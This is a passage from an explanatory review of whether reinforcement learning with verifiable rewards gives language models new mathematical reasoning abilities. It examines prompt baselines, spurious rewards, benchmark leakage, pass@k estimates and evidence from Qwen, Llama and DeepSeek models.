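| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Oat-Zero | 64.3 | 79.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.6 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6 | 83.9 | 0.0 | 15.7 |

On MATH500 the gains are still 13 to 22 points. Some of that may come from the prompt, because Liu and colleagues got 61.8 and 69.0 percent from the two Qwen2.5-Math models when they prompted them with only the question. Measured from those scores, Oat-Zero's gains would be about 12 and 10 points.

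The gains on AIME'25, a competition newer than the models, are mostly tiny. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to older tests. Alternatively, AIME'25 may be too hard for these models, and with only 30 problems, a real gain of a few points is easy to miss. Open Reasoner Zero's gain is too large to be explained by variation between random seeds, so at least one of these training runs helped on new problems.

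Scores after training can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues reported 43.3 percent on AIME'24 for their 7-billion-parameter Oat-Zero, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.0 percent over ten seeds. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that another model's AIME'24 score fell from 46.7 to 30.9 percent under standardised tests, while some other models' scores hardly changed.

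### Rewards without information

Shao and colleagues happened to run something close to a format-only control, a version of their training in which the reward depended only on the form of the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13.8 points on MATH500 and reached 63.2 percent, almost exactly the score Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the model without that training. This suggests that Shao and colleagues' baseline was low mostly because of formatting.

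Training with random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Rewarding correct answers therefore added only 7.7 points more than rewarding at random. The dispute over baselines does not affect this difference, because both versions started from the same model and were evaluated on the same test.

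Training on random rewards can still change a model. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Because the rule works unevenly, it tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing computer code that they cannot run, and spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from 65 percent to over 90 percent. If a model's most common behavior also helps it answer correctly, strengthening that behavior will raise its score. The same rewards did not raise scores for Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

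Changing the prompt can raise scores nearly as much. On a web page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team shows that placing irrelevant text around the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Over that prompt-only baseline, training with random rewards added about 2 points, and training with correct rewards added about 10.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that such surprising shortcuts, including training on one example, worked on tasks the model could already solve given several attempts. They failed on unfamiliar tasks, where ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards could still succeed. A result from Qwen on competition mathematics is therefore a poor guide to what reinforcement learning does with other models or tasks. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models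 as well as Qwen2.5, because Qwen2.5 models already follow instructions and reflect on their answers before any reinforcement learning.

### Leaked problems

Tu and colleagues tested for memorised problems by showing models the first 80 percent of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 58 percent of the MATH500 problems correctly, but none of the AIME'25 problems. A Llama 3 model answered 2.8 percent of the MATH500 problems correctly and none from AIME'25. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the Qwen model was worse than the Llama model at completing the missing text, so it is not better at completing questions in general.

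The zero on AIME'25 is weaker evidence than it looks. The same Qwen model solves only about 9 percent of those problems when given the full text, so it would score close to zero with a fifth of each problem missing, whether or not there was a leak. A fair control needs new problems that are as easy as those in MATH500. Exact reproduction of the hidden words is better evidence. For example, given the first 40 percent of one MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it.

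*Reasoning or Memorization?* (AAAI-26) avoids the problem by using a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. Random and wrong rewards did not help on these problems, while correct rewards steadily improved performance past what the paper calls the base model's performance boundary. The test items cannot have leaked, but the models had certainly seen arithmetic in pretraining, so the experiment does not rule out task exposure.

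### Counting many attempts

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 60 percent of its attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 5 to 30 percent. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

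Pass@k captures this by counting a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Running exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so testers usually draw a larger number *n*, count the correct ones *c*, and calculate for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If fewer than *k* attempts are wrong, every choice contains a correct one and the result is 1. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

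If one of five attempts is correct and *k* is 2, six of the ten possible pairs miss the correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. A simpler method uses the success rate of one in five to calculate 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. That method gives estimates that are too low on average, while the formula above is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average.

Yue and colleagues applied this to base models and their trained versions, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six mathematics tests. Unlike Munjal and colleagues, they sampled both models in the same way. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. As *k* grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one test, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME'24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at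 least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and followed its scores, in percent:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
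| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained and base models score almost the same with 256 attempts. The researchers also tried five other algorithms, and with that many attempts all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500. These figures support the claim that base models catch up, but not the paper's stronger claim that they consistently overtake trained models. Only the longer training left the trained model clearly behind the base model, by 5 points, or about 43 problems, on the Omni-MATH test.

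Most of the model's gain from the later steps was also specific to its training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt score rose by 16 points on those problems and by 3 points on the test problems.

Yue and colleagues gave the base model the training prompt without worked examples, which explains at least part of the gap between 34.5 and 64.6 percent. This exaggerates the gain from reinforcement learning at one attempt. The base model has the same disadvantage at 256 attempts but still catches up, which makes that result more convincing.

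Less varied answers explain only part of the trained models' disadvantage. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

They also argue that every line of reasoning in the trained models already exists in the base model, because the base model gives the trained model's answers a low perplexity. They checked this on two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can hide a decisive step that the base model is very unlikely to take. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a one-in-a-million chance, the answer's perplexity rises by only about 1.4 percent, but the base model would almost never write that answer.

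### Lucky guesses

Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get at least one correct answer on 64 percent of the problems. A high pass@1024 could therefore come partly from guessing, and a base model with more varied answers would guess more distinct numbers.

Yue and colleagues reply with several checks. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME'24, they removed problems that the model sometimes got right without working, and the base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18 of 30. They then read the answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. After leaving out one unclear case for the base model, they found sound reasoning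 for five of its six problems and for four of the trained model's six.

The paper's standard for sound reasoning seems lenient. It gives a base model's answer to a problem about 900 residents as an example of correct work. The method is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 100 too little. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73, partly by luck, though its work is far better than a random guess.

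Programming gives stronger evidence, because a wrong program rarely passes every hidden test. The pattern was the same there, although the starting models had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation. In a sample of problems from one programming test, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, including 19 of the same 20.

Another reply is to use a different measure, such as CoT-pass@k, which Tu and colleagues describe. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are valid. Reinforcement learning often looks better by this measure, which suggests that some of the base models' successes after many attempts are lucky. However, the measure depends on a reliable judge of reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

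### Evidence for new skills

Pass@k can detect a new skill. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on written solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k score stayed well above the base model's at every number of attempts. This agrees with Wang and Heckel, who found that such models kept their lead after equal training.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same contrast with fewer attempts. On AIME'24, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions led its starting model by 5.7 points at one attempt and 13.5 at ten. DeepScaleR, trained by reinforcement learning, led its starting model by 9.0 points at one attempt but only 0.2 at ten. On AIME'25, though, DeepScaleR's lead fell only from 4.4 points to 2.2.

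Longer training may give a different result. Tu and colleagues review ProRL, a 2025 study that trained for much longer while keeping the model close to a reference copy and periodically resetting that copy. ProRL reports solutions that did not appear in samples from the starting model, with the largest gains where that model had been weakest. The trained model's scores mostly held up when Tu and colleagues measured them again. On AIME'25, for example, they measured 33.9 percent, compared with the published 33.3. But ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so its results are limited evidence of what a base model can learn by reinforcement learning alone.

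In Yue and colleagues' experiment, longer training lowered pass@256. The two results need not conflict, because the training procedures were very different. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps on 2,000 problems without a reference copy. Tu and colleagues also describe a theorem-proving study that gave extra reward to correct proofs the model was unlikely to generate. The extra reward improved results over many attempts, which fits the idea that ordinary GRPO mostly strengthens answers that are already common.

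Combining known skills is another way to get past the base model. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model solves it in 12 percent of attempts. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but by Li and Liu's definition the training created the ability to solve the problem, because in practice nobody would have found a solution by sampling the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems into a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

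Changing the pretraining gives the most direct evidence about where the skill comes from. Liu and colleagues gave a small Llama 3.2 base model the same reinforcement learning with and without extra pretraining on mathematics. The model barely improved without the extra pretraining and improved much more with it, especially after further training on question-answer pairs. The gains from reinforcement learning evidently depended on the model's earlier training data. But nobody outside Meta knows exactly what was in Llama's original training data, so the experiment shows the effect of adding mathematics, not the effect of having none.

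A researcher can rule out earlier exposure only by generating all the pretraining data. One could train a small model from scratch on arithmetic problems of up to five steps, confirm that it never solves ten-step problems in several thousand attempts, and then apply reinforcement learning to problems of six or seven steps. If the model then solved ten-step problems, it would have a new ability that earlier exposure could not explain. If it succeeded only when the pretraining data contained a few ten-step problems, reinforcement learning would have brought out something already present in that data. Either result would be clear, but only for small models and simple problems.

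### Which claims survive

| Claim about reinforcement learning | Result of the controls |
|---|---|
| It raises the share of single attempts that succeed | Holds with both models in the same set-up, by 13 to 22 points on MATH500 for four Qwen pairs |
| The gain depends on correct rewards | Mostly false for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, true on newly generated arithmetic |
| It creates self-reflection | False for DeepSeek-V3-Base, which already reflected |
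| It solves problems that the base model cannot solve in hundreds of attempts | Little sign of it in the models Yue and colleagues tested; reported for longer training |
| It teaches reasoning that pretraining did not contain | Untested in any of these models, because their full pretraining data is unknown |

The original claim combines the claims in the first and last rows of the table. A single benchmark gain supports only the first, and only if the base model had a fair prompt. None of the comparisons in the table contradicts the last. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts has the skill in some form, but failing every attempt does not show that the skill is absent, since the model may need more attempts or a better prompt.

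### Stronger models

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of the models in these experiments. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, especially Qwen2.5, which is unusually unsuitable for separating the skills a model had before reinforcement learning from those it gained through it. DeepSeek-V3-Base is far larger, but Liu and colleagues examined only how it answers and reflects before reinforcement learning.

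The practical lesson about baselines applies to models of any size, since a bad template can ruin a large base model's score too. The finding that base models catch up is much harder to generalize. The researchers who reported it say that larger training runs, better exploration, and many rounds of interaction with an environment might give a different result. Leading developers now train models to use tools over many steps, where small improvements at each step compound, as in the 20-step example.

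The tests would also need harder and newer problems. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96 percent of MATH500 when given 256 attempts at each problem, which leaves only 19 problems where a trained model could show a new ability. For a strong model, the problems must be ones that its base version fails to solve in thousands of attempts and that appeared after its training data was collected. Outsiders can write such problems, but only the leading developers can test their own base models on them.
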